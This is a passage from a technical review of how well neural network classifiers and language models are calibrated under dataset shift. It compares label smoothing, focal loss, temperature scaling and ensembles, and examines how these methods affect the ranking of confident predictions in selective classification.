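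Roschewitz and colleagues formed ensembles of three networks chosen at random from those they had trained. The ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever correction they used. Scaling each network before averaging gave a lower ECE under shift than scaling the average, but on source data the opposite was true for five of the eight tasks. The reason may be that averaging well-calibrated networks produces an ensemble that is underconfident on source data. Scaling afterwards would remove that underconfidence, while scaling beforehand would leave it in place to offset overconfidence under shift.

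Unrelated images were very useful for calibrating single networks, but they often worsened the calibration of ensembles on shifted data, particularly for retinal images, mammograms and tissue slides. They worsened the ensembles' calibration on source data even more. Averaging the networks' predictions had probably already lowered confidence enough.

Penalties can overshoot in the same way. Qin and colleagues averaged five networks per method and measured mean ECE on corrupted images.

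| Ensemble members | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Label smoothing | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Adaptive smoothing, separate labels | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| Adaptive smoothing, shared labels | 4.4% | 4.0% |

Averaging the predictions of several networks cut the calibration error of cross-entropy by more than half on both datasets, from 16.7% and 10.7% for a single network. Adding label smoothing reduced the error further on CIFAR-10-C but increased it slightly on ImageNet-C. All the ensembles were fairly well calibrated at the two highest severities. On clean and mildly corrupted images, the ensembles of smoothed networks were much worse calibrated than the rest, because their members were already well calibrated and averaging made the combined predictions underconfident. The version with shared labels avoids this by adjusting the smoothing to the confidence of the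 whole ensemble, which calibrates the average instead of each member.

Roschewitz and colleagues compared uncorrected ensembles on eight tasks. Ensembles trained with both penalties had a lower ECE on shifted data than cross-entropy ensembles on every task, but often a higher ECE on source data.

Ensembles need members whose predictions can differ. In the satellite study, Lehmann and colleagues found that averaging five linear classifiers that used the same frozen features did not prevent the loss of calibration under corruption. A classifier based on a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Roschewitz and colleagues got their best calibration overall by ensembling separately fine-tuned foundation models, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging.

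## Calibration of text classifiers and language models outside their training domain

On images, pretraining affected calibration under shift more than the choice of loss did. Most text classifiers start from a pretrained language model, so a fair test of a loss keeps that model fixed and changes only the fine-tuning. In such tests, label smoothing often lowers the expected calibration error (ECE) on text from a new domain but can raise it severalfold on text from the training domain.

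### Three pairs of tasks

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained models with 110 million parameters each. They trained on one dataset per task and also tested on a second one with the same labels:

- **Inference:** decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models trained on SNLI and met other kinds of text in MNLI.
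- **Paraphrase:** decide whether two texts mean the same. Training used questions from Quora, and the shifted test used tweets (TwitterPPDB).
- **Common sense:** pick the most plausible of four continuations. Training used SWAG, and the shifted test used HellaSWAG, an adversarial version.

Each cell gives BERT first and RoBERTa second. The last three columns show ECE averaged over five runs, and the accuracies are for models trained with cross-entropy.

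| Test set | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (source) | 90.0 / 91.2% | 2.5 / 1.9% | 1.1 / 0.8% | 7.1 / 6.4% |
| MNLI | 73.5 / 78.8% | 7.0 / 3.6% | 3.6 / 1.5% | 3.7 / 4.5% |
| Quora (source) | 90.3 / 91.1% | 2.7 / 2.3% | 1.0 / 0.9% | 6.3 / 6.1% |
| TwitterPPDB | 87.6 / 86.7% | 8.5 / 9.6% | 7.2 / 7.9% | 6.3 / 8.9% |
| SWAG (source) | 79.4 / 82.5% | 2.5 / 1.8% | 0.9 / 0.8% | 10.0 / 8.8% |
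| HellaSWAG | 34.5 / 41.7% | 12.6 / 11.9% | 12.8 / 11.2% | 5.7 / 2.1% |

Label smoothing had a higher ECE than cross-entropy on every source task but a lower one in five of the six comparisons under dataset shift. It had a lower ECE than temperature-scaled cross-entropy in only three of those six, and the difference was large only on HellaSWAG.

### Why smoothing hurts at home and helps away

The cross-entropy models were well calibrated on source data, so smoothing had little overconfidence to correct there. Desai and Durrett gave the correct label a target probability of 0.9 and split the remaining 0.1 among the other classes. If a label in a three-class task has a true probability of 90%, this loss is lowest at a prediction of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 81.5%. Applied to the accuracies in the table, the same calculation gives an expected underconfidence of 7 to 9 points on the source tasks,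 and the measured ECEs were 6 to 10%.

Under shift, accuracy falls faster than confidence, and the initial underconfidence offsets part of the resulting gap, as it did for label smoothing on ImageNet-v2. This may not explain all of the improvement on HellaSWAG. If RoBERTa with cross-entropy was overconfident in every bin there, its mean confidence was about 54%. The calculation lowers that by only 4 points, but ECE fell by almost 10. The rest could come from a change in accuracy, which the study does not report for the smoothed models, or from the model becoming less confident on unfamiliar text.

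Temperature scaling failed on HellaSWAG because BERT needed almost no correction on the source data. Its best temperature was 0.99 on SWAG but 3.61 on HellaSWAG. Scaling also raised the ECE of the models trained with label smoothing on all three source tasks, although a suitable temperature should reduce uniform underconfidence. This is possibly because the temperature was fitted using smoothed labels.

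### Harder shifts and other losses

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, compared calibration methods on T5. They trained it on natural language inference, product reviews and hateful-comment detection, with two shifted test sets for each task. They computed ECE with 100 bins of equal size.

| Test set | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, scaled | Label smoothing |
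|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (source) | 86.5% | 8.4% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| HANS | 55.1% | 37.3% | 28.9% | 26.8% |
| ANLI | 31.3% | 54.3% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| Amazon reviews (source) | 91.0% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 6.8% |
| SST-5 | 69.7% | 13.5% | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| SemEval | 55.0% | 21.8% | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| Civil comments (source) | 86.1% | 7.7% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| Hate Speech | 75.5% | 17.2% | 11.1% | 9.0% |
| Implicit Hate | 60.6% | 28.8% | 21.4% | 20.6% |

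Temperature scaling calibrated models better than label smoothing did on all three source datasets and on three of the six shifted ones. Neither method came close to fixing the worst cases. On ANLI, T5 was no more accurate than random guessing among three classes, but its mean confidence was 86% with cross-entropy and 78% with label smoothing.

Chen and colleagues also measured confidence separately for right and wrong answers. On MNLI, label smoothing lowered confidence more for right answers (9.6 points) than for wrong ones (7.4 points).

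As an alternative, they trained a second T5 on validation data to judge whether the first one's answer was right, and used its probability of "True" as the confidence. Under shift, this confidence fell from 70% on Amazon reviews to 35% on SST-5, a larger drop than in the first model's accuracy, which fell from 91% to 70%.

Focal loss has had less testing on shifted text. Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT with five losses and tested it on three pairs of domains, including one with film reviews as the training domain and restaurant reviews as the new domain. Label smoothing, focal loss and the maximum mean calibration error penalty gave better calibration than cross-entropy or a loss based on the Brier score. Xiao and colleagues recommend focal loss for its low ECE both in and out of domain, and temperature scaling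 as the post-hoc correction. But they compared the losses without temperature scaling, so the experiment does not show whether focal loss still helps after each model is scaled with its own temperature.

### Three kinds of confidence in a language model

A model that generates text can express confidence in several ways, and calibrating one need not calibrate the others.

- **Next-token probability** is the probability of the next word or word piece, out of the whole vocabulary. Fine-tuning losses act on this.
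- **Answer-choice probability** is the probability of one option's letter divided by the total for all the letters. If a model gives A 30%, B 10%, and C and D 5% each, with the rest on words such as "The", its answer-choice confidence in A is 60%.
- **Stated confidence** is text the model writes, such as "I am 90% sure". A loss can change the token probabilities without changing this number.

Open-ended answers complicate calibration because many wordings can mean the same thing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) studies calibration after grouping answers by meaning. Its theory predicts such calibration only for models trained with cross-entropy, and gives no reason to expect it after reinforcement learning. The prediction also doesn't cover label smoothing, because label smoothing changes the target distribution.

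Few studies change the fine-tuning loss of a large language model and then test the model on unseen domains. Sumit and colleagues, for instance, tested focal loss on Qwen3 under repeated self-training rather than a change of domain. The studies that do test unseen domains have mostly used multiple-choice questions and answer-choice probabilities.

### Smoothing over a whole vocabulary

Gemma2-2B, a small language model, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. With label smoothing of 0.1, the target probability is about 0.9 for the correct token and 0.0000004 for every other token. The loss is therefore lowest when the correct token's logit exceeds the others by 14.7, compared with 3.6 for a classifier with four classes.

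Label smoothing affects multiple-choice answers differently in a language model than in a four-class classifier, because the language model spreads the smoothing over its whole vocabulary. Suppose A has a 60% chance of being right and B 40%, and smoothing is 10%. The classifier minimizes its loss by giving A 56.5%. The language model minimizes its loss by giving A about 54% and B about 36%, and spreading the other 10% over the vocabulary. Dividing by the total for the four letters returns these to about 60% and 40%. At the minimum of the loss, smoothing over a vocabulary causes almost no underconfidence in answer choices. Any reduction in overconfidence must therefore come from its effect on training before that minimum is reached.

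Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, tested this kind of smoothing during instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They treat the instruction data as the source and the test questions as a shifted domain. The table gives ECE on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, without and with smoothing.

| Model | Tuned on Alpaca | Tuned on Tulu3 | Tuned on OpenHermes |
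|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.4% → 9.4% | 9.6% → 2.8% | 7.1% → 1.4% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 11.3% → 7.3% | 5.0% → 1.2% | 3.8% → 1.6% |
| Gemma2-2B | 34.3% → 12.5% | 34.1% → 2.0% | 35.3% → 1.6% |

ECE also fell in all nine comparisons on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and accuracy on the two tests changed by at most about one point. This is a better result than label smoothing achieved on BERT's source tasks, but the baseline models had no temperature scaling, which might have reduced ECE as much.

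Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's features less diverse, which harms calibration on new domains, and that smoothing preserves diversity. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023) offers some support for the claim about fine-tuning. It found that RoBERTa was well calibrated at filling in masked words before fine-tuning, and it attributes later miscalibration to forgotten features.

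Label smoothing is also harder to compute with little memory, because it needs the sum of all logits, whereas memory-saving implementations of cross-entropy keep only the correct token's logit. For 8,192 tokens in Gemma2-2B, a standard implementation used 28,000 MB to compute the loss and its gradients, and a custom one by Huang and colleagues used 1,164 MB.

### Vocabulary size and model size

In the LLaMA3 family, smoothing helped the 8-billion-parameter model most, the 3-billion one less and the 1-billion one least. The proposed explanation is a limit on how confident a small model can be:

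1. The last layer receives $D$ numbers, each no larger than $\sigma_h$, so their vector has a length of at most $\sigma_h\sqrt{D}$.
2. The output matrix stretches a vector by at most a factor $\sigma_C$. The logit vector's length is therefore at most $\rho\sqrt{D}$, where $\rho = \sigma_C\sigma_h$.
3. For a given length, the most confident prediction has one high logit and equal values for all the others. With a large vocabulary $V$, the gap is then about $\rho\sqrt{D}$.

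The highest possible next-token probability is therefore about

$$\frac{1}{1+|V|\,e^{-\rho\sqrt{D}}}$$

With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a hypothetical $\rho$ of 0.3, the limit on the model's confidence is 75% for $D = 2{,}048$ and 99.9% for $D = 4{,}096$. Penalizing overconfidence does not help a model that cannot become overconfident.

The limit exists, but it may not explain the results, because training can enlarge the weights and so raise $\rho$. Gemma2-2B, with 2,304 hidden units and a very large vocabulary, was also by far the most overconfident model on MMLU. Huang and colleagues attribute this to soft-capping, which compresses Gemma's logits into a fixed range. But this narrows the gaps between logits, so it cannot by itself make a model more confident.

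### Penalising only what the model already knows

A pretrained model has already learned many of the facts in its fine-tuning data. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA questions that it could already answer. Accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but confidence kept rising. On questions it could not yet answer, accuracy and confidence rose together.

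The CogCalib method therefore adds a calibration penalty only to known examples. It counts an example as known if its cross-entropy is below a threshold, and updates the threshold during training by checking which answers the model gets right on a separate set. The penalty can be label smoothing, margin-based smoothing or an entropy penalty. The table gives ECE after training on OpenBookQA. Business and Psychology are groups of MMLU questions.

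| Method | OpenBookQA (source) | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Business | Psychology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 11.2% | 18.0% | 13.5% | 18.4% | 23.4% |
| Cross-entropy, scaled | 9.9% | 15.9% | 10.4% | 16.1% | 21.3% |
| Selective label smoothing | 2.5% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 9.8% | 14.8% |
| Selective margin smoothing | 3.7% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 8.2% | 14.4% |
| Selective entropy penalty | 7.3% | 2.8% | 4.9% | 3.8% | 9.5% |

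All three penalties beat temperature scaling on every set, but the scaled model is a weak baseline. Its ECE was still 9.9% on the source task, where scaling brought BERT and RoBERTa to about 1%, so its temperature was probably too low. The entropy penalty's ECE was higher on OpenBookQA than on three of the four shifted sets in the table, which would fit a model that started out underconfident.

A control experiment gives better evidence that the choice of which examples to penalise matters. When Wang, Shi and colleagues penalised the same number of examples but chose them at random, both accuracy and calibration were worse. Penalising every example also lowered accuracy.

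### After preference tuning

Chat models usually go through preference tuning, which trains them towards answers that people or other models prefer. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, found that this left four open models badly overconfident on multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and a medical set, then measured its expected calibration error (ECE) on similar questions and, as the shifted test, on ARC-Challenge.

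| Method | Llama3.1-8B-Tulu | Vicuna-7B | Olmo2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-tuned model | 19.5 / 12.1% | 14.2 / 8.5% | 15.6 / 13.3% | 20.1 / 13.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 11.3 / 6.8% | 6.0 / 2.2% | 6.7 / 11.6% | 8.0 / 9.9% |
| Label smoothing | 19.0 / 10.1% | 12.2 / 8.2% | 10.1 / 5.0% | 18.7 / 11.2% |
| Calibration-aware fine-tuning | 2.4 / 6.9% | 3.8 / 3.3% | 5.4 / 2.3% | 6.5 / 4.2% |
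| Version with an ECE term | 9.0 / 8.1% | 4.7 / 6.7% | 9.9 / 7.8% | 9.8 / 7.3% |

The calibration-aware method in the table uses ordinary cross-entropy on the correct letter. Xiao, Hou and colleagues left out an explicit calibration term because adding one made little difference. The method's advantage over label smoothing is hard to attribute to the loss, since smoothing should lower confidence further on the same questions. Differences in training may have mattered more.

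The version with an ECE term also trains on the text of the questions. It groups questions into bins by confidence, measures the accuracy in each bin and moves each confidence towards its bin's accuracy. The Llama model's accuracy on the source questions rose from 62% to 83%, but ECE was higher than with plain fine-tuning in all eight comparisons. Training on the ECE term alone reduced accuracy to 25%, the level expected from guessing, with an ECE near zero.

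ARC-Challenge was easier than the source questions for all four preference-tuned models. The Llama model, for example, answered 78% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, compared with 62% of the source questions. The test therefore shows whether calibration carries over to new questions, but not whether confidence falls when accuracy does. On ARC-Challenge, plain fine-tuning calibrated two models clearly better than temperature scaling did, Vicuna worse, and the Llama model about equally well. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses the same four models and adds open-ended questions, with both matched and shifted test domains.

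## Ranking correct predictions above errors

In selective classification, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. For example, a clinic might accept a classifier's answer when its confidence is above 80% and send the other X-rays to a radiologist. If the clinic sets the threshold to suit the classifier, the outcome depends only on how the predictions rank by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) does not measure this ranking, and a loss that lowers ECE can make the ranking worse. Label smoothing consistently makes it worse, while focal loss does much less harm in most tests.

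### Coverage and risk

Let $r_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For $n$ predictions and a threshold $\tau$, coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\{i: r_i \ge \tau\}|}{n}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\sum_{i:\, r_i \ge \tau}(1-c_i)}{|\{i: r_i \ge \tau\}|}$$

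The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Higher accuracy and better ranking both lower it, whereas AUROC depends only on the order of correct predictions and errors.

Suppose a calibration loss changes the confidences of four predictions as follows.

| Prediction | Outcome | Confidence with cross-entropy | Confidence with calibration loss |
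|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 99% | 77% |
| B | right | 98% | 74% |
| C | right | 97% | 71% |
| D | wrong | 94% | 78% |

Accuracy is 75% with both losses. The calibration loss lowers mean confidence from 97% to 75%, so the ECE, computed with bins ten points wide, drops from 22% to zero. But the ranking goes from perfect to as bad as possible, and AUROC falls from 100% to zero. With cross-entropy, a threshold of 95% accepts A, B and C, which gives 75% coverage with no errors. With the calibration loss, the wrong prediction has the highest confidence, so risk at 75% coverage is 33%.

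Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare risk-coverage curves with that of a perfect ranking, which accepts every correct prediction before any error. With this ranking, a classifier with accuracy $a$ would have zero risk up to a coverage of $a$, and a risk of $1 - a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. At 76% accuracy and 95% coverage, the lowest possible risk is 20%. Real classifiers have a higher risk than this limit, partly because some images are ambiguous and partly because the confidences are in the wrong order. The gap grew with corruption severity on CIFAR-10-C, and it also grew on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

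### Temperature scaling barely changes the order

Temperature scaling can change the order of confidences across images only when there are more than two classes. Suppose one image has a single plausible rival class, with a logit 1 below the top one, and another image has nine rival classes, each with a logit 3.3 below the top one. Their confidences are 73% and 75%. At a temperature of 2 they become 62% and 37%, so the first image now has the higher confidence.

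In practice, temperature scaling has little effect on ranking. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser and Papernot found that it lowered the ECE of three networks but left their distance from the perfect ranking almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on validation data made ranking slightly worse, and that even the best temperature for the test set improved it only negligibly.

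Fitting a temperature to a cross-entropy network leaves its ranking of predictions roughly unchanged. A calibration loss changes the network's weights, and if this worsens the ranking, fitting a temperature afterwards is unlikely to correct it.

### Ranking under different losses

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several methods that improve calibration and measured how well confidence separated correct predictions from errors. The table gives AUROC, averaged over three runs. The logit penalty applies to the sum of the logits' absolute values.

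| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Logit penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 90.8% | 81.9% | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 93.2% | 85.3% | 91.1% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 92.9% | 84.5% | 91.4% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvMixer | 92.0% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 85.0% | 82.9% | 82.7% | 84.2% |
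| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 87.8% | 86.8% | 86.2% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.5% | 85.3% | 85.5% | 85.6% |

Cross-entropy had the highest AUROC in every row of the comparison. Label smoothing lowered AUROC by 6 to 9 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1 to 2 on CIFAR-100. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, also lowered it, as did the other calibration methods tested. A ResNet-18 on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

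Focal loss did much better than label smoothing on CIFAR-10. With ResNet-110, it cut ECE from 4.1% to 1.6% and changed AUROC by no more than the variation between runs. Its largest drop in AUROC in the table is 1.4 points. Singh and colleagues measured a 6-point drop for focal loss on CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, so the size of the drop evidently depends on the network or the training setup.

Label smoothing places more errors among the most confident predictions. A loose threshold that accepts 95% of the ResNet-110's correct predictions on CIFAR-10 accepts about the same share of errors with either loss (45.0% with cross-entropy and 44.8% with label smoothing). Averaged over all levels of coverage, however, label smoothing raises risk from 1.0% to 2.5%, so the harm must occur at stricter thresholds, where a user most needs the answers to be right.

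Zhu, Cheng and colleagues attribute the damage to a difference between the goals of calibration and ranking. Calibration at 80% confidence requires one error for every four correct predictions, whereas a perfect ranking gives every correct prediction higher confidence than any error. The penalties reach the right mixture by lowering confidence on all images, which makes the network underconfident on the ones it classifies correctly. This fits the view of Wang and colleagues that penalties erase information about which images are hard.

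Calibration and ranking are compatible in principle. A network that gave the true probability of each class would be perfectly calibrated, and ranking its predictions by confidence would give the lowest possible risk at each coverage.

### How smoothing weakens the order

With smoothing amount $\varepsilon$ and $K$ classes, the label smoothing loss is lowest when the network predicts $(1-\varepsilon)\eta_k + \varepsilon/K$ for a class with true probability $\eta_k$. This shrinks every confidence but keeps their order, so it is not obvious why label smoothing should change the ranking. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* that a real network reaches this minimum only on images it fits well, and they look for the cause of the change in the training gradients.

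Averaged over the possible labels of an image, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k - \eta_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability. For the smoothed loss it is $p_k - (1-\varepsilon)\eta_k - \varepsilon/K$. Label smoothing therefore adds the difference:

$$\frac{\partial (L_{\text{LS}} - L_{\text{CE}})}{\partial z_k} = \varepsilon\left(\eta_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

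Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a positive value pushes the logit down. The term $1/K$ is the same for every class, so it has no effect on the probabilities. The remaining term, $\varepsilon\eta_k$, pushes each logit down, and it pushes the top logit down harder when the prediction is more likely to be right.

In a ten-class problem with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a network might be 90% confident in its predictions on two images. The first prediction has a 95% chance of being right, and the second has a 50% chance, with the other 50% on a single other class.

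| | Probably right | Doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of the predicted class | 95% | 50% |
| Added push down on the top logit | 0.085 | 0.040 |
| Added push down on the rival logit | −0.005 | 0.040 |
| Resulting narrowing of the gap | 0.090 | 0 |

Before smoothing, the network has the same confidence in both images. Smoothing narrows the gap on the image the network probably has right but does not change it on the doubtful one, so the doubtful image ends up with the higher confidence.

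At the same time, cross-entropy acts in the opposite direction. It pushes the top logit of the doubtful image down by 0.40 and that of the other image up by 0.05, a difference of 0.45. With label smoothing, it pushes both down, by 0.44 and 0.035 respectively, so training still separates the two images, but the difference shrinks by 10% to 0.405. This arithmetic gives the direction of the effect, but its size has to be measured in experiments.

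Xia and colleagues checked one consequence on images outside the training set by comparing the top logits of correct predictions and errors with similar confidence. In a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing, errors had higher top logits than correct predictions, whereas the two were about equal with cross-entropy. The same pattern appeared less clearly in a Vision Transformer and in a network that labels street scenes.

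The account concerns the added term in the smoothed loss. It does not cover focal loss, which has no such term.

### ImageNet and street scenes

To isolate the effect of label smoothing, Xia and colleagues trained networks from scratch with simple recipes and varied only the amount of smoothing. They trained a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer on ImageNet and evaluated them on 40,000 images. They also trained a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel, on Cityscapes street scenes.

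Label smoothing slightly lowered the error rate at full coverage on these tasks. As coverage fell, the smoothed networks soon became worse than the cross-entropy networks, and stronger smoothing made them worse still. On ImageNet, coverage at a 1% error rate was close to zero for every smoothed network. Measuring confidence by entropy instead of the top probability gave similar results.

In one street scene, both segmentation networks misclassified part of the pavement as road. The network trained with cross-entropy assigned this region relatively low confidence, while the one trained with label smoothing made some of its most confident predictions there. A car that requested help only when confidence was low would have had no warning from the label-smoothing network.

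In smaller tests, smoothing also worsened AURC for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a network that rates film reviews and networks trained on two tables of customer data. The effect was weaker on the customer data, which Xia and colleagues attribute to simpler distributions that a network can fit well. These tests also contained few errors, so their estimates of risk are noisy.

Earlier surveys of public ImageNet models found that some very accurate classifiers are surprisingly bad at selective classification. Xia and colleagues found label smoothing in the training code of several of these models, including EfficientNet, Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt, though the models' papers sometimes don't mention it. They suggest that smoothing is one cause of the poor selective classification. Because the public models also differ in many other ways, this evidence is weaker than the results of Xia and colleagues'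 controlled runs.

### Photographs mixed with sketches

If smoothing does the most harm where a network fits badly, that harm should be evident on shifted images. Xia and colleagues combined their 40,000 ImageNet photographs with the 50,889 drawings of ImageNet-Sketch, which show the same classes. For each network, they accepted only the predictions on the 10% of images where it was most confident, about 9,090 images. The figures come from the 2025 revision of their paper, for which they retrained the networks.

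| Network and smoothing | Photographs accepted | Errors | Sketches accepted | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 7,940 | 94 (1.2%) | 1,148 | 74 (6.4%) |
| ResNet-50, ε = 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 (2.3%) | 1,666 | 296 (17.8%) |
| ResNet-50, ε = 0.2 | 6,808 | 225 (3.3%) | 2,280 | 549 (24.1%) |
| ResNet-50, ε = 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 (3.8%) | 2,362 | 647 (27.4%) |
| Vision Transformer, none | 8,529 | 90 (1.1%) | 559 | 35 (6.3%) |
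| Vision Transformer, ε = 0.1 | 8,229 | 158 (1.9%) | 859 | 102 (11.9%) |
| Vision Transformer, ε = 0.3 | 7,618 | 254 (3.3%) | 1,470 | 294 (20.0%) |

At the usual smoothing of 0.1, the ResNet-50 accepted 45% more sketches than with cross-entropy and made four times as many errors on those it accepted. The 518 additional sketches came with 222 additional errors, a rate of 43%. Smoothing had lowered the model's overall error rate on the combined set, but that improvement does not seem enough to justify accepting these sketches. Errors on photographs also rose, though less steeply.

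This result helps show whether a calibration loss makes confidence fall when accuracy does. Smoothing lowers confidence everywhere, which often reduces ECE on shifted images. Here it also made the network worse at assigning lower confidence to sketches than to photographs. A user who judged the smoothed network by ECE alone could think it more reliable under shift, then get more wrong answers above the confidence threshold.

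### Dividing the logits by their norm

The higher top logits of the errors offer a way to repair the ranking. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, proposed a correction after training that subtracts the mean $\mu$ from all logits and divides the result by its $p$-norm. In the version that Xia and colleagues use, the largest normalised logit replaces confidence:

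$$s = \frac{\max_k (z_k - \mu)}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

They tried integer values of $p$ from 1 to 8 and kept the one with the lowest AURC on validation images. The predicted class doesn't change.

Suppose a thousand-class network gives one image top logits of 12 and 10 and another 15 and 13, with all other logits at zero. The softmax confidence depends on the gap between the two leading logits, which is 2 in both cases, so both images get a confidence of 88%. With $p = 5$, the normalised scores are 0.935 and 0.924. The image with the larger logits ranks lower because its top logit exceeds the second by a smaller proportion.

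In a smoothed network, an error tends to have a higher top logit than a correct prediction of the same confidence. Normalising the logits moves such errors down the ranking. This brought the smoothed networks' error rate close to that of the cross-entropy networks at low coverage, and the smoothed networks kept their lower error rate at full coverage. Some of the information about difficulty that seems lost in the probabilities therefore remains in the size of the logits, but a single temperature can't recover it.

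Normalisation made little difference for cross-entropy networks, as expected from the explanation. In these networks, correct predictions and errors of equal confidence have about the same top logits, so the size of the logits does not help distinguish them. Cattelan and Silva had already found that some models do not benefit from normalisation, and advised using the ordinary softmax confidence for those models.

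Normalisation does not fix every ranking error. In one Cityscapes scene, both the label-smoothed and the cross-entropy network ranked a large misclassified area high, with or without normalisation. The normalised score is also not a probability, so anyone who needs calibrated confidence as well as a good ranking has to fit a further correction that converts the score into a probability of being correct.

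### Later evidence on smoothing and ranking

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compares label smoothing with soft labels, which record how human annotators divided their votes on each item. Smoothing neither helped nor clearly harmed the model's ranking of items by uncertainty. The correlation that measures this ranking was between 0.45 and 0.49 at every smoothing strength, compared with 0.49 for one-hot labels.

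However, ranking items by ambiguity is a different task from ranking correct predictions above errors. A model can be rightly unsure about every ambiguous item and still be confidently wrong about a clear one. The study itself treats its result as consistent with the account of Xia and colleagues. Its explanation is that smoothing softens every label equally and so gives the model no information about which items are doubtful.

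The same study measured the KL divergence between human and predicted label distributions on three groups of items that differed in ambiguity. With one-hot labels, the divergence rose from 0.158 on the clearest items to 0.299 on the most ambiguous. With smoothing at 0.3, which applies a uniform penalty, it was about 0.177 on all three groups, which is better on ambiguous items and slightly worse on clear ones.

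### Training for ranking

A loss can also target the risk-coverage curve directly. Zhou and colleagues write the AURC as a weighted loss in which each example's weight depends on its rank:

$$\text{AURC} = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ln(1-G(r))\,\ell\bigr]$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary loss of an example and $G(r)$ is the share of predictions with confidence at or below $r$. An example at the 90th percentile of confidence has a weight of 2.3, and one at the 10th percentile has a weight of 0.1. A confident error gets more weight because it raises risk at almost every coverage. Focal loss instead gives the smallest weight to confident, correct predictions.

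Because the order among very confident predictions is mostly noise, Zhou and colleagues proposed a variant that gives all examples above a confidence threshold the same weight. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, this cut ECE from 3.0% to 1.5%, while focal loss raised it to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 92.4%. Their main results cover ECE and accuracy but not AUROC or AURC, so they do not show that a loss derived from ranking improves ranking. Zhou and colleagues also found that the public code for Tao and colleagues' dual focal loss weights examples in the opposite direction to the loss's stated purpose, which casts doubt on the published explanation of why that loss calibrates well.

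Zhu, Cheng and colleagues noticed that late in training, a ResNet-110's accuracy on CIFAR-10 kept rising while its AUROC fell. Stopping early would preserve the ranking but reduce accuracy, so they looked instead for flat minima, which are settings of the weights where small changes hardly affect the loss. They reasoned that a correct prediction with a wide margin over the other classes should stay correct after such changes, so flatness should go with a larger confidence gap between correct predictions and errors.

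Their method combines two existing techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation lowers the loss at the worst point in a small neighbourhood of the current weights, and stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from several stages of training. The table compares the combination with ordinary training for the ResNet-110.

| Dataset | ECE, ordinary | ECE, flat minima | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, flat minima |
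|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.1% | 0.5% | 90.8% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.7% | 3.4% | 85.0% | 87.2% |

Calibration and ranking improved together, so one need not come at the expense of the other. Ranking also improved under shift. On CIFAR-10-C, averaged over 15 corruptions and five severities, AUROC rose from 79.5% to 84.7% for the ResNet-110 and by 3 to 4 points for three other networks. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to training sets with very unequal class sizes and again found better ranking with flat minima. They also found that many methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs make it harder to separate correct predictions from errors, because they leave the network underconfident on images it classifies correctly.

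## Detecting inputs from outside the known classes

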